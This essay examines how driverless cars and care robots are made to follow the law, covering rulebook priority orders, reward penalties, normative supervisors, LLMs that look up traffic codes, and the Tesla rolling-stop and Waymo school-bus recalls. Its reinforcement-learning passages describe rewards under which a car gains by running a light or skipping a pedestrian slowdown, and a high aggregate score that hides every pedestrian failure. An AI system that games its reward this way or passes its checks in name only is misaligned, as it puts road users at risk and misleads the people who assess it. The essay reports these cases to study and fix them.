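Sometimes every available option breaks some rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for such cases from nuTonomy, a company that developed driverless cars. No situation counts as impossible under this method. If all the outcomes are bad, the car picks the least bad one.

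In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. A speed rule might count the seconds the car spends above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. If the rule recorded only whether a collision happened, braking would not lower the score in that case.

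The rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. When the rules form a single list, this means comparing scores from the top down in what mathematicians call a lexicographic order, as a dictionary compares words letter by letter.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) built a planner on this principle and illustrated it with a broken-down vehicle. In a simpler version, a van has stalled in the car's lane, a solid line runs down the middle of the road, and the oncoming lane is empty. The car can wait, cross the line, or try to squeeze past within its own lane. The scores here are made up.

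| Manoeuvre | Collision | Lost progress | Crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cross the line, pass and return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squeeze past and clip the van's mirror | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Halder and colleagues' example, avoiding a collision ranks first, then making progress, then not crossing the line. The collision rule eliminates squeezing past. Waiting and crossing the line tie on collision, so progress decides, and the car crosses the line. If the line ranks above progress, the car waits. If a careless designer puts the line first, progress second and collision last, the car squeezes past and clips the mirror. The rules and scores are the same in all three cases, so the order alone determines whether the car drives lawfully.

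Many planners use weights instead of a ranking. Suppose a collision counts ten times as much as a point of lost progress, and oncoming traffic makes it impossible to cross the line. Squeezing past and hitting the mirror carries a penalty of 11. Waiting carries a penalty of 5 at first, but once the lost progress reaches 12, the planner will choose to squeeze past. A planner that ranks avoiding collisions first would keep waiting, however long the delay.

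A strict ranking has the opposite fault, because a trivial difference in a high-ranked rule outweighs a huge difference in a lower one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two paths that score 3.005 and 3.006 on the more important rule, and 100 and 2 on the less important one. A strict ranking selects the first path because its score on the more important rule is 0.001 lower, even though it does far worse on the other. They therefore sort violations into bands, so that driving 0.5 km/h over the limit might count the same as driving 1 km/h over, while 10 km/h over counts as worse.

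Bands also make the calculation easier, because a program can pack the scores into one number. With the digits in the order collision, progress, line, the three manoeuvres become 050, 011 and 110, and the program chooses the lowest. The actual planner uses binary digits. But somebody has to decide where each band begins, and this affects how the car treats the law. If the first band for speeding covers anything up to 5 km/h over the limit, a car that has to speed slightly has no reason to exceed the limit by 1 km/h rather than 5.

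Ranking safety first needs similar care. If the top rule scores the *risk* of a collision, a parked car will always score better than a moving one, because driving always carries some risk. The designer has to specify how small a risk counts as zero. Google in effect set a very low threshold when it capped its cars at 25 mph, which held up the traffic behind them.

### Who sets the order?

Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation, based on public debate, set the priorities between conflicting rules. A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules, so a regulator could settle the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Several countries could also share a basic rulebook and each add local rules.

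The team proves that some changes to the rulebook never reverse a preference it already contained. Engineers can safely rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom. But adding a rule higher up can reverse existing preferences. New statutes often take priority over existing rules, so engineers would have to recheck the car's behaviour after each such change.

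The right order can also depend on the vehicle and the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driverless cars, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against the flow of traffic. For the ambulance, progress ranks above the rules about where to drive. *ScenicRules* also proposes software that starts with a default order and swaps priorities to match people's preferences between sample journeys as closely as possible. This seems reasonable for choosing between a smooth ride and a quick one. But if the people consulted dislike waiting behind vans, the software could end up ranking progress above the rule against crossing a solid line, even though their impatience doesn't change the law.

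Researchers' rankings don't always follow legal importance either. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules by priority level. Obeying traffic lights is on level 7, while yielding to traffic that has the right of way is on level 1, along with limits on jerky acceleration. The rules on turn signals and choice of lane are placeholders that the car can never violate. This setup may be adequate for testing a planner, but no traffic code treats yielding as comparable to a comfortable ride.

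### Rolling through stop signs

Prakken's view that rules should guide a driverless car rather than govern it implies that the car may sometimes break the law even without a legal excuse. He gives two examples of illegal but socially acceptable driving. One is keeping pace with a queue of cars that are all a few miles per hour over the limit. The other is passing a stationary vehicle, such as the stalled van, where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming.

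Tesla applied a form of this idea in October 2020, in the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. A person still had to supervise the car, so it was not driverless, but the software decided how to approach a stop sign. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a "rolling stop" function that let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first.

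The function worked only if seven conditions were met. The user had to have switched it on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

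Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, and the day after the second meeting it decided to disable the function through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function, and the report describes the risk only as a possible increase in collisions.

Plenty of human drivers do the same thing, as the recordings from German junctions suggest, and Tesla's conditions were stricter than most drivers' habits. But the case for breaking the rule was weak. In Prakken's queue, a car that keeps to the limit holds up the people behind it, whereas a car that makes a full stop at a junction with nobody nearby delays its occupants by a few seconds and hardly affects anyone else.

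Stopping fully at a stop sign also protects people the driver has not noticed. Tesla's function relied on the software finding that the junction was empty, so if it missed a cyclist, the car would roll through when stopping mattered most. Tesla had also turned what would be one driver's bad decision into a policy for a whole fleet.

The recall shows that a manufacturer may have to remove a deliberate violation before anyone has been hurt. It doesn't refute Prakken, because his examples have better reasons behind them. Disabling the function didn't solve the whole problem. Fortune (2023) reported in February that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 vehicles with the software, partly because they might not stop completely at junctions and might drive straight on from a lane reserved for turning.

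For the stalled van, legislators can write an exception for stationary vehicles, or someone can approve the violation at the time. Either is better than leaving the decision to the manufacturer. Halder and colleagues recommend requiring approval for every deliberate violation, either from a remote safety operator or from an automated checking system. Without approval, the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. German law requires a human to approve, which is slower but prevents one program from approving another's violation.

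### Crashes that the car cannot avoid

The German statute also contains rules for accidents in which some harm is unavoidable. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill for the law on autonomous driving, requires a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are in danger whatever the car does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

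Some cases are easy to settle. The car must hit a parked van to avoid a pedestrian, so a rulebook would rank danger to life above damage to property. The car may not choose between two pedestrians by age, so no rule could use a person's age to decide whom to protect.

Germany's autonomous driving law does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to save three. The law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. The quoted provisions also don't explain how to compare risks. Suppose swerving carries a 5% chance of killing the passenger, and braking in lane carries a 20% chance of killing a cyclist. Putting life before property doesn't help, because both options endanger a life, and neither does the ban on using personal characteristics. Cars will probably face choices like this more often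 than a choice between certain deaths, because a car can seldom predict with certainty who will die.

Many researchers have studied such choices by asking the public. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people what a car should do in simple situations, such as when it must either kill a pedestrian or drive into a wall and kill its passenger. They concluded that it was important to study which "moral algorithms" to program into cars.

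Prakken disputes the priority given to such dilemmas. He says Dutch courts hardly ever see them and concentrate on whether the driver took enough care to avoid getting into one. In the closest case he mentions, a roe deer ran out of a forest at night, and a driver swerved into the left lane and crashed into another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. Prakken thinks researchers should work first on "legal algorithms" for careful driving that doesn't hold up traffic too much.

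Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops in 8.5 metres, before it reaches the child. At 50 km/h, it is still travelling at about 38 km/h when it reaches the child, so it matters whether there is a wall to steer into only at the higher speed. The car's speed as it approaches parked vans outside a school therefore matters more than any rule about steering into walls.

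The shortage of court cases is weaker evidence. People react to a deer in a fraction of a second, and nobody can prove afterwards that they chose what to do. A driverless car may calculate several paths and keep a record of them, so a court could treat the same accident as the result of a decision. The ruling on the deer also would not apply straightforwardly to driverless cars, because it depended on the danger to the driver, and an empty delivery vehicle has nobody inside.

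J. Christian Gerdes and colleagues at Stanford have proposed settling the remaining dilemmas by the duty of care that road users owe one another. The designer would ask what the car owes each person instead of counting lives. A car owes the cyclist in the next lane a safe distance. If someone runs out in front of it, the car should brake as hard as it can but not swerve into the cyclist, who has done nothing to cause the danger. One advantage is that courts already apply a duty of care to human drivers. The approach would probably also reassure cyclists more than a rule under which the car might hit them to reduce the total harm.

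A rulebook can represent part of this idea. Censi and colleagues use one rule for collisions that are the car's fault and a lower-ranked rule for collisions that a third party causes. In their example, the car cannot stop in time for an obstacle in its lane, so it hits the obstacle instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. They also tested an unavoidable collision with slow oncoming traffic, and the car took a different path when the rule against at-fault collisions ranked higher than when the two rules ranked equally.

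Avoiding fault is a poor first priority, though. Suppose a person runs into the road and the driverless car can miss them only by hitting a parked car. The person would be at fault if they were hit, but the driverless car would be at fault if it hit the parked car. A driverless car programmed to avoid fault above everything else would therefore hit the person. The German rule forbids that, so a designer would have to rank human life above property first and use the duty of care only to choose among the remaining options.

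### A secret that endangers someone else

Care robots have more time to decide than a car about to crash, but their conflicting duties are harder to rank. Suppose a robot manages the medicines of a man with epilepsy. At 7:30 one morning, it detects what looks like a seizure. He recovers, tells the robot not to tell anyone, and says he will drive his granddaughter to school at 8:30. The law of confidentiality protects what the robot has learned. But if he has a seizure at the wheel, he could kill the girl or someone else on the road.

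In W v Egdell (1990), the English Court of Appeal held that the public-interest exception to confidentiality allowed a psychiatrist to pass on his report about a dangerous patient against the patient's wishes. California's Supreme Court had gone further in Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California (1976), holding that when a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

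These two rulings would produce different programs. The English case permits the psychiatrist to speak, while the Californian case imposes a duty. A programmer who writes "keep health information confidential unless another person is in serious danger" has written only a permission, so a robot that stayed silent while the man drove off would comply with the rule.

Looking for the smallest breach that would still protect the girl is more useful than ranking the norms by source, which doesn't settle this conflict either. The robot can start by telling the man that he must not drive after a seizure and offering to arrange a lift. If he accepts, it may not need to tell anyone that morning. If he refuses, it can alert a clinician who already treats him and must keep his information confidential. That reveals much less than calling his daughter or the police. The message needs to include the apparent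 seizure and the planned journey, but not his other prescriptions.

The clinician can then decide whether to tell anyone else. It makes sense to leave this to a person because the robot may have mistaken a faint for a seizure, or the man may have meant that his neighbour was driving. The clinician can ask him, and may also know how well his epilepsy is controlled.

### Handing the decision to a human

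If the law has already fixed the priority between two rules, as it has between a police officer and a traffic light, the machine should apply it without asking a human. Asking a human makes more sense when two legal duties have equal rank and the answer depends on something the machine judges badly, such as a person's capacity or the seriousness of a threat. This only works if there is enough time before the harm to reach someone, get a decision and act on it.

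In the epilepsy case, the robot has an hour. If the clinician usually takes 20 minutes to call back and needs 10 minutes to talk to the man, the robot has to send the alert by 8:00. It can use the first half hour to try to persuade him.

A car in traffic has little time to consult a human. If a remote supervisor took ten seconds to respond, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 139 metres. German law therefore requires the car to stop safely before it contacts the supervisor. This works when a stalled van blocks the road, but not when a child is in the road and the car must react at once. Under the Bundestag bill, the supervisor must be an individual person, who may be responsible for several vehicles if they can still carry out their duties for each. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the car must refuse it and stop safely.

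Care robots often can't pause safely the way a car can by stopping at the roadside. If someone is bleeding on the floor, waiting for an answer makes things worse. Asking for help can also infringe the right in dispute. Calinescu and colleagues write that a care robot should normally ask for the user's consent before it calls a human operator. The man with epilepsy and the person on the kitchen floor have both refused such a call. If the robot contacts a clinician anyway, it overrides part of that refusal, even if the clinician tells nobody else.

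The designer also has to decide what the machine should do if nobody answers. Suppose it is 8:20, the clinician has not called back, and the man is looking for his car keys. Keeping quiet would protect his privacy, but other people's lives would be at risk in ten minutes. A short message to an emergency service seems easier to justify than silence.

A default of this kind can backfire even when it works as intended. If the man learns that the robot will report him, he may switch it off before his next seizure, and then nobody will know he had one. He should at least hear about the default before he agrees to have the robot in his home. The robot will need the default less often if the care provider has a clinician on call early in the morning and at night, but the provider has to pay for that, and a clinician who receives dozens of alerts on each shift may start approving them without looking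 closely.

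## Can a machine learn to obey the law from training, or by reading it?

Rulebooks and SLEEC rules depend on people writing down in advance what a machine should do. Most driving software instead learns from data, as Jian, Yu and colleagues point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026). Human drivers have to pass a theory test to get a licence, but its training usually includes nothing similar. Adding all the missing rules by hand isn't practical, because traffic codes are long, differ between countries and keep changing.

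Developers have therefore tried training machines to behave lawfully, and giving them the text of the law to read while they work.

### Copying what people do

In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what a driver did from what the driver saw. It is scored on how closely it matches the driver, whether or not the driver obeyed the law. A model that copied the drivers in Maierhofer's motorway recordings would often follow other vehicles too closely, as many of those drivers did. Developers could remove the offending recordings, but they would need a way to recognise an offence, which brings back the problem of formalising the law.

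A care robot could learn bad habits in the same way. Staff with eight residents to dress before breakfast may fasten buttons that residents could fasten themselves. A robot trained on recordings of their work would learn to do the same, even though English regulations require care providers to support people's independence.

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) measured how much law a model learns from imitation. They trained it on about 20,000 images from a driving simulator, each paired with the steering and throttle of an automated driver. They checked the model's decisions on about 3,600 other images against three parts of the British Highway Code. The car had to adjust its speed to the conditions, keep a safe distance, and slow down for people with priority, such as pedestrians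 at a zebra crossing.

The model passed 92.9% of the checks overall, but every time the pedestrian rule applied, it failed to slow down. These failures barely lowered the overall rate, presumably because few of the images showed pedestrians with priority. Learning by imitation may not be the only cause, since the model also imitated poorly, with a throttle setting that was wrong by almost half of the full range on average.

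### Putting a price on a violation

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and receives a score for each, called a reward. Suppose a designer gives a car one point for every second it saves and deducts 20 points for running a red light. If the light will stay red for another 30 seconds, the car gains a net 10 points by running it. Like a fleet operator that treats compensation as a running cost, the car breaks the law whenever the points it gains exceed the penalty.

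A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent this but could make the car too cautious. If it is 99% sure that a light is green, driving on carries an expected penalty of 10 points, so it is worth waiting up to 10 seconds for a clearer view. The reward in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) is meant to balance the two risks. Violations carry a heavy penalty, correct stops earn a moderate reward, and unnecessary stops carry a penalty of the same size as that reward. The car still didn't obey traffic rules consistently, so the developers added a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle that makes the car stop where it should.

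Dagda and colleagues used a reward to correct the model they had trained by imitation. For each action the model might take, software predicts the car's motion over a short period and checks the rules that apply. The reward is:

(rules kept − rules broken) / rules that apply + 0.05 × rules kept / rules that apply − deviation²

The deviation is how much the model's steering and throttle differ from the automated driver's. It keeps the model close to the driving it learned from.

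Leaving the deviation aside, a car scores 1.05 if all three rules apply and it obeys them all. If it fails to slow down for a pedestrian but obeys the other two rules, it scores 0.37, a drop of 0.68. If only the pedestrian rule applies, breaking it lowers the score from 1.05 to −1, a drop of 2.05. The same violation therefore lowers the score by only a third as much when the other two rules also apply.

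In an extreme case, this changes what the car should do. Suppose the automated driver is at full throttle, which counts as 1, and the car must release it completely to slow down for the pedestrian. That deviation loses the car one point. When only the pedestrian rule applies, slowing down is worth it because it saves 2.05 points. When all three rules apply, it saves only 0.68, so the car scores higher by driving on. Different weights would fix this, but a designer could easily miss the problem without working through the numbers.

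The reward helped a lot in the tests. The best version passed 97.6% of the checks and slowed down every time the pedestrian rule applied. Compliance with the following-distance rule rose only from about 87% to 90%, probably because it also depends on what other vehicles do. But when the team removed the speed rule from the reward, violations of the pedestrian rule rose from zero to 5.4%, even though the pedestrian rule was still in the reward. Engineers who change one rule would therefore have to test the others again.

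The test could also miss violations, because the software relied on a separate vision model's descriptions of each scene in both training and testing. If the vision model missed a pedestrian, the software would not apply the pedestrian rule, so the car would neither get a penalty in training nor fail the check in testing. The results for icy roads suggest that the vision model did make errors. Reward training raised compliance on those roads from 43.6% to 100%, but the team had collected its data in clear and rainy weather, so the "icy" roads may have been wet.

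The pedestrian check requires only that the car begin to slow down, so a car could pass the check and still hit someone. The team tested the model's decisions on recorded images, and the model never drove a car. The best version braked more and accelerated less than the others, and the reward had no term for completing the journey. On a real road, that version might hold up traffic as the Google car did.

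Designers can also treat duties as constraints, as *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does, instead of giving each violation a penalty that other gains can outweigh. The machine looks for the best way to do its job that satisfies its duties, so no amount of saved time can justify a violation. The method does not yet handle conflicting duties.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is a further problem in care. Nobody could let a robot learn by ignoring real patients' refusals, so it would have to practise on simulated patients or actors. It would then learn to recognise the refusals that programmers and actors thought of.

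### Seeing a violation coming

A car can reach a point where every option is unlawful even though each earlier step was legal. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car approaching a no-overtaking sign while overtaking a long truck. A planner that looks two seconds ahead detects the problem only when it is too late to return to the right-hand lane.

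One approach uses German motorway rules written in temporal logic, including the safe-distance rule. The reward depends on the margin by which the car satisfies a rule. From this, a neural network learns to estimate how well the car will comply over the longer run from any given position. An ordinary planner discards paths that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and uses the network's estimates to help choose among the rest. The network therefore can't steer the car into a crash that the planner has foreseen.

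The team added a no-overtaking sign to each of 100 recorded motorway scenarios. In one example with the sign at 300 metres, an ordinary planner began to avoid the left lane at 250 metres and the trained network at about 230, which is two-thirds of a second earlier at 108 km/h. Part of this gain may come from a longer detection range, because the network received information about the sign from 100 metres away and the ordinary planner from only 50.

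Huang and colleagues report how well the network predicted its rewards and which positions it preferred, but not how often the car broke the rules. Their results therefore show earlier reactions, but not how much more lawful the driving became. The network's estimates were also unstable for the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left, which depends on several vehicles at once. The reward also allowed compliance to be traded against progress, with weights of 10 and 8 respectively.

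### A supervisor for a trained machine

A trained model that does well in tests may still break the law in a new situation. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues therefore put a separate program, the supervisor, between the model and its actions. At each step, the supervisor works out which actions the rules forbid and removes them, and the model chooses the best of those that remain.

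The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties, prohibitions and permissions in which rules can have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates it with a traffic light. One rule forbids proceeding on red, and another permits turning right on red if it is safe. The program also needs rules about which actions count as "proceeding" or "unsafe". Turning right counts as proceeding, so the permission is an exception to the ban. Moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe.

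The tests used the video game Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. At certain times it can eat the ghosts for extra points, but here the rules forbade that. In the 2022 study, Neufeld also used the supervisor during training, to decide when the agent deserved a penalty. These are the results for a small maze with one ghost:

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
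|---|---|---|
| Trained only to score points | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Trained only to score points, with supervisor | 46.6% | 0 |
| Trained with penalties, with supervisor | 86.3% | 0.001 |

With penalties alone, the agent still committed about one violation in every seven games. The supervisor removed nearly all of these, so the agent must usually have had a lawful move available that it had not learned to choose. But when the agent had been trained only for points, the supervisor greatly reduced its wins. Neufeld compares this to a car that doesn't learn that a private road is closed to it until it gets there. A car that learned about such roads in training would have taken another route from the start.

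The supervisor doesn't always make the agent less successful. In a larger maze, Neufeld and colleagues used it with an agent that had been eating about 1.7 ghosts a game. The agent stopped eating ghosts and won 92 of 100 games, up from 87.

Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which behaviour is most compliant. Suppose one way of playing leads to two violations and another to three. The totals are −2 and −3 with a penalty of 1, and −200 and −300 with a penalty of 100. The first is better either way, so a designer who ranks compliance above points doesn't have to work out how large the penalty for each violation should be.

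The supervisor is weakest when every available action is unlawful. It then scores each action by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, and recommends the action with the highest score. Suppose a car can either hit a pedestrian, which breaks one rule, or cross a solid line without signalling, which breaks two. All else being equal, the supervisor would recommend hitting the pedestrian. A rulebook that ranks human life first would avoid this.

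The 2022 training method also had trouble with duties that arise only when another duty has been broken. For example, if a car must stay in its lane but must signal if it does leave, the method penalizes it equally for leaving with or without a signal. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) presents a training method that handled such duties in case studies.

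### Giving a car the traffic code

A car could look up the law as it drives instead of relying on what a model learned in training. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, built a system that does this with the language model GPT-4o. The model first describes the car's camera images, including anything that might matter legally, such as a crosswalk or a lane marking. Software then searches a legal library for text close in meaning to the description, selecting relevant paragraphs first and then the five most relevant sentences.

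The language model next separates binding rules from safety advice and checks whether each action that fits the car's route, such as turning left while slowing down, is lawful and whether it is safe. Only actions that pass both tests remain. The library for Boston contained parts of the city's traffic rules, 12 sections of Massachusetts law, two chapters of the state driver's manual, 12 court cases and 10 unwritten driving norms.

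The team wrote 30 situations that might be difficult for a driver, such as passing a stopped school bus on a divided road, and paired them with actions to make 76 test cases. The model judged all 76 correctly with the library and 82% of them correctly without it. The full system was right on 32 of 35 real camera images.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers found the situations by reading Boston's rules and the driver's manual, both of which supplied text for the library. At least one of the "correct" answers is also doubtful. It treats driving straight through a T-junction at constant speed as unlawful because the manual tells drivers who "may have the legal right-of-way" to make sure others are yielding. That is safety advice, which the system was supposed to distinguish from law.

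Retrieving the law and reasoning about it took two seconds on average when the model explained its decision. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. When the model gave only its verdicts and the rule numbers, the delay fell to 0.67 seconds, or about 9 metres. Cai and colleagues consider this fast enough for general decisions, which a car might update once a second, and they leave braking and steering to other software. The full explanations would be most useful to somebody checking the system, but they take too long for updates once a second.

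The team also ran the system in a real car in Los Angeles while a human drove. They describe two situations that the system judged correctly but give no overall accuracy.

Finding the right law is harder when there are more laws to search. Jian and colleagues divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used models to label each one with the traffic situations it covers, chosen from 227 categories. A language model without extra help found 96% of the categories that applied, but only 19% of those it chose were correct. For example, if a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often labelled it as being about junctions. Letting the model look up official definitions raised the share of correct choices to 40%.

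Training the model on examples had the opposite effect. Of the categories it chose, 87% were correct, but it found only 39% of those that applied. A car with this fault would overlook laws, which is usually worse than considering too many. Jian and colleagues' own method, which gives the model a learned prompt for each category, found 95% of the applicable categories, and 76% of its choices were correct. They used a small model, and GPT-4o is two years old, so current models would probably do better on both tests.

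A language model's advice doesn't have to be final. Manas and colleagues describe another planner that retrieves traffic rules and removes unlawful manoeuvres from the car's options. In a no-passing zone, for example, it disables lane changes for overtaking. This works like Neufeld's supervisor, except that the software finds the relevant rules itself.

### Giving a care robot the law on consent

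A care robot could use the same method. Kolt and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis software that complies with standards of care and the law on informed consent and discrimination. A care robot should often find the right text more easily than a car would, because a few provisions cover most everyday care. If a woman pulls her arm away while a robot is dressing her, the robot needs to consult the first few sections of the Mental Capacity Act.

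The robot has to ask her whether she was refusing or had a sore shoulder, because it can't find that out by reading the Act. It usually has time to ask, but it should stop moving before it reads anything, since an arm that moves at 10 centimetres a second would pull the sleeve another 20 centimetres during a two-second delay. A fixed rule could stop the arm at any sign of resistance, and a language model could then help decide what to do next.

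Privacy is a bigger problem for health robots than for driverless cars. If the language model runs on a company's servers, the robot may have to send pictures of a half-dressed person there to find out what the law requires. Sending them would itself count as processing health data, and the care provider needs a legal ground for that. A smaller model inside the robot would avoid the transfer but would probably make more mistakes.

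### Reading an unclear rule

A machine that finds the right rule may still have to interpret it. Kolt and colleagues survey proposals to borrow methods from lawyers, including work by He and colleagues and by Caputo from 2025. One method is to compare a new case with earlier decisions. Another is to use canons of interpretation, conventions for reading legal texts and deciding which sources to consult. He and colleagues apply this idea to the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for training its models. Those principles can be as ambiguous as a statute. A third method is to consider the purpose of a rule and general principles such as fairness. Kolt and colleagues thought that AI systems could not yet do this well, but expected them to improve.

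The method a robot uses to interpret a rule can change what it does. A literal reading of the revised rule for the home robot ALMI delays the emergency call for someone on the floor who only groans, as if they had refused it. But the delay exists to protect people's decisions, and someone who can only groan may not have made one, so a reading based on purpose allows an immediate call. A robot that compared cases might call immediately or wait, depending on whether the closest earlier case involved a person in pain or one annoyed at being disturbed.

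Reading the rule by its purpose gives the better answer here, but it also leaves the machine more room for error, as with the scooter rider in the park. A sensible compromise might be to let the robot go by purpose when that leads it to call for help, and hold it to the literal wording when acting would involve touching someone who has not agreed.

An agreed method could at least make decisions more consistent. If two copies of the same robot treat the same groan differently, residents and their families can't know what to expect. A developer could test for this by describing one case in several ways and counting how often the robot's answer changes. The test would not show whether the answer was right, since a robot told to read every rule literally might answer consistently and still leave every groaning person on the floor for a minute.

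### When the law changes

If a city lowers its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, developers may have to retrain a model that learned the old limit in training. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason for keeping the rules in a separate supervisor, where engineers can change them without changing the model. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) describes a similar design for cars. The system translates new traffic laws into formal constraints and makes the car replan when it is about to break one.

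Changing the supervisor works better for new prohibitions than for new permissions. If a city starts to allow right turns on red, the supervisor will stop blocking them, but a car that learned from penalties never to make them may keep waiting, which is lawful but might annoy the drivers behind.

A system that reads the law needs only new documents when the rules change. When Cai and colleagues replaced Boston's rules with Singapore's, the system correctly classified a right turn on red as illegal. This is a single example, and the model might have given the same answer without the new documents. Singapore drives on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in Boston. Language models also retain law from their training, so a car could go on applying a repealed rule if the search failed to find the new one.

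### Noticing mistakes

When a supervised agent breaks a rule, the supervisor saves a report of the time and the situation. In the Pac-Man tests, researchers used these reports to find four places in the maze where the agent could be left with no lawful move. They added a rule that kept the agent away from those places when a ghost was near, and it then ate no forbidden ghosts in 100 games. Reports from cars could show similar patterns, such as a junction where cars repeatedly got stuck in the middle.

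A trained model without a supervisor leaves no such record, so developers have to find its mistakes through testing. They need separate results for each rule, because an average score can hide the fact that a model never slows down for pedestrians. A system that reads the law can name the rules behind its decision, which lets a lawyer check whether it interpreted them correctly. But if it misses a relevant rule, its explanation may still look complete, and the lawyer would have to know the law well enough to notice the omission.

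None of these records will show a fact the machine missed. If a care robot doesn't hear a resident say no, its supervisor has nothing to report, and its explanation will cite the correct law on consent. To catch this, the care provider would have to ask residents how the robot treats them, or have staff watch it at work.

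## How lawfully do driverless cars and health systems behave in use?

The clearest public record of how well driverless cars follow a single legal rule comes from school buses in Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus that is displaying its stop signals to stop and remain stopped. The rule leaves almost no room for interpretation, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles breaking it. From autumn 2025, these cameras repeatedly filmed violations by driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

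### Why the cars drove past school buses

In the cases that Waymo investigated first, the cars had detected the school bus and had stopped or were stopping, but then set off again too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as school buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car past to clear the way.

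Keeping clear of buses and stopping for them are both sensible norms. They should not have conflicted here, because a bus with its stop arm out is not about to move. The software created the conflict by making a wrong prediction, and then put the wrong norm first. Engineers who tested the new predictions for general accuracy might have had little reason to check school buses specifically.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm went back in. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report of a different manoeuvre, in which a car came out of a side street, passed in front of a bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while looking into a rise in such incidents.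 The company updated the software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Five of them happened that month, after software updates meant to solve the problem, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated. The district asked Waymo to suspend its service around schools when students were arriving and leaving, and Waymo refused. A suspension would have been a crude but effective form of regimentation during those hours, because it would have taken the cars off the roads around schools.

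Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software, so it did not change how they drove.

The violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo slows down but does not stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it. By then, the cameras had recorded at least 22 violations that school year, with children visible in seven. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the count had reached 24 by mid-January. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded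 nine more since May 2025. Any Atlanta violations from before the August release would need a different explanation from the one in the recall report.

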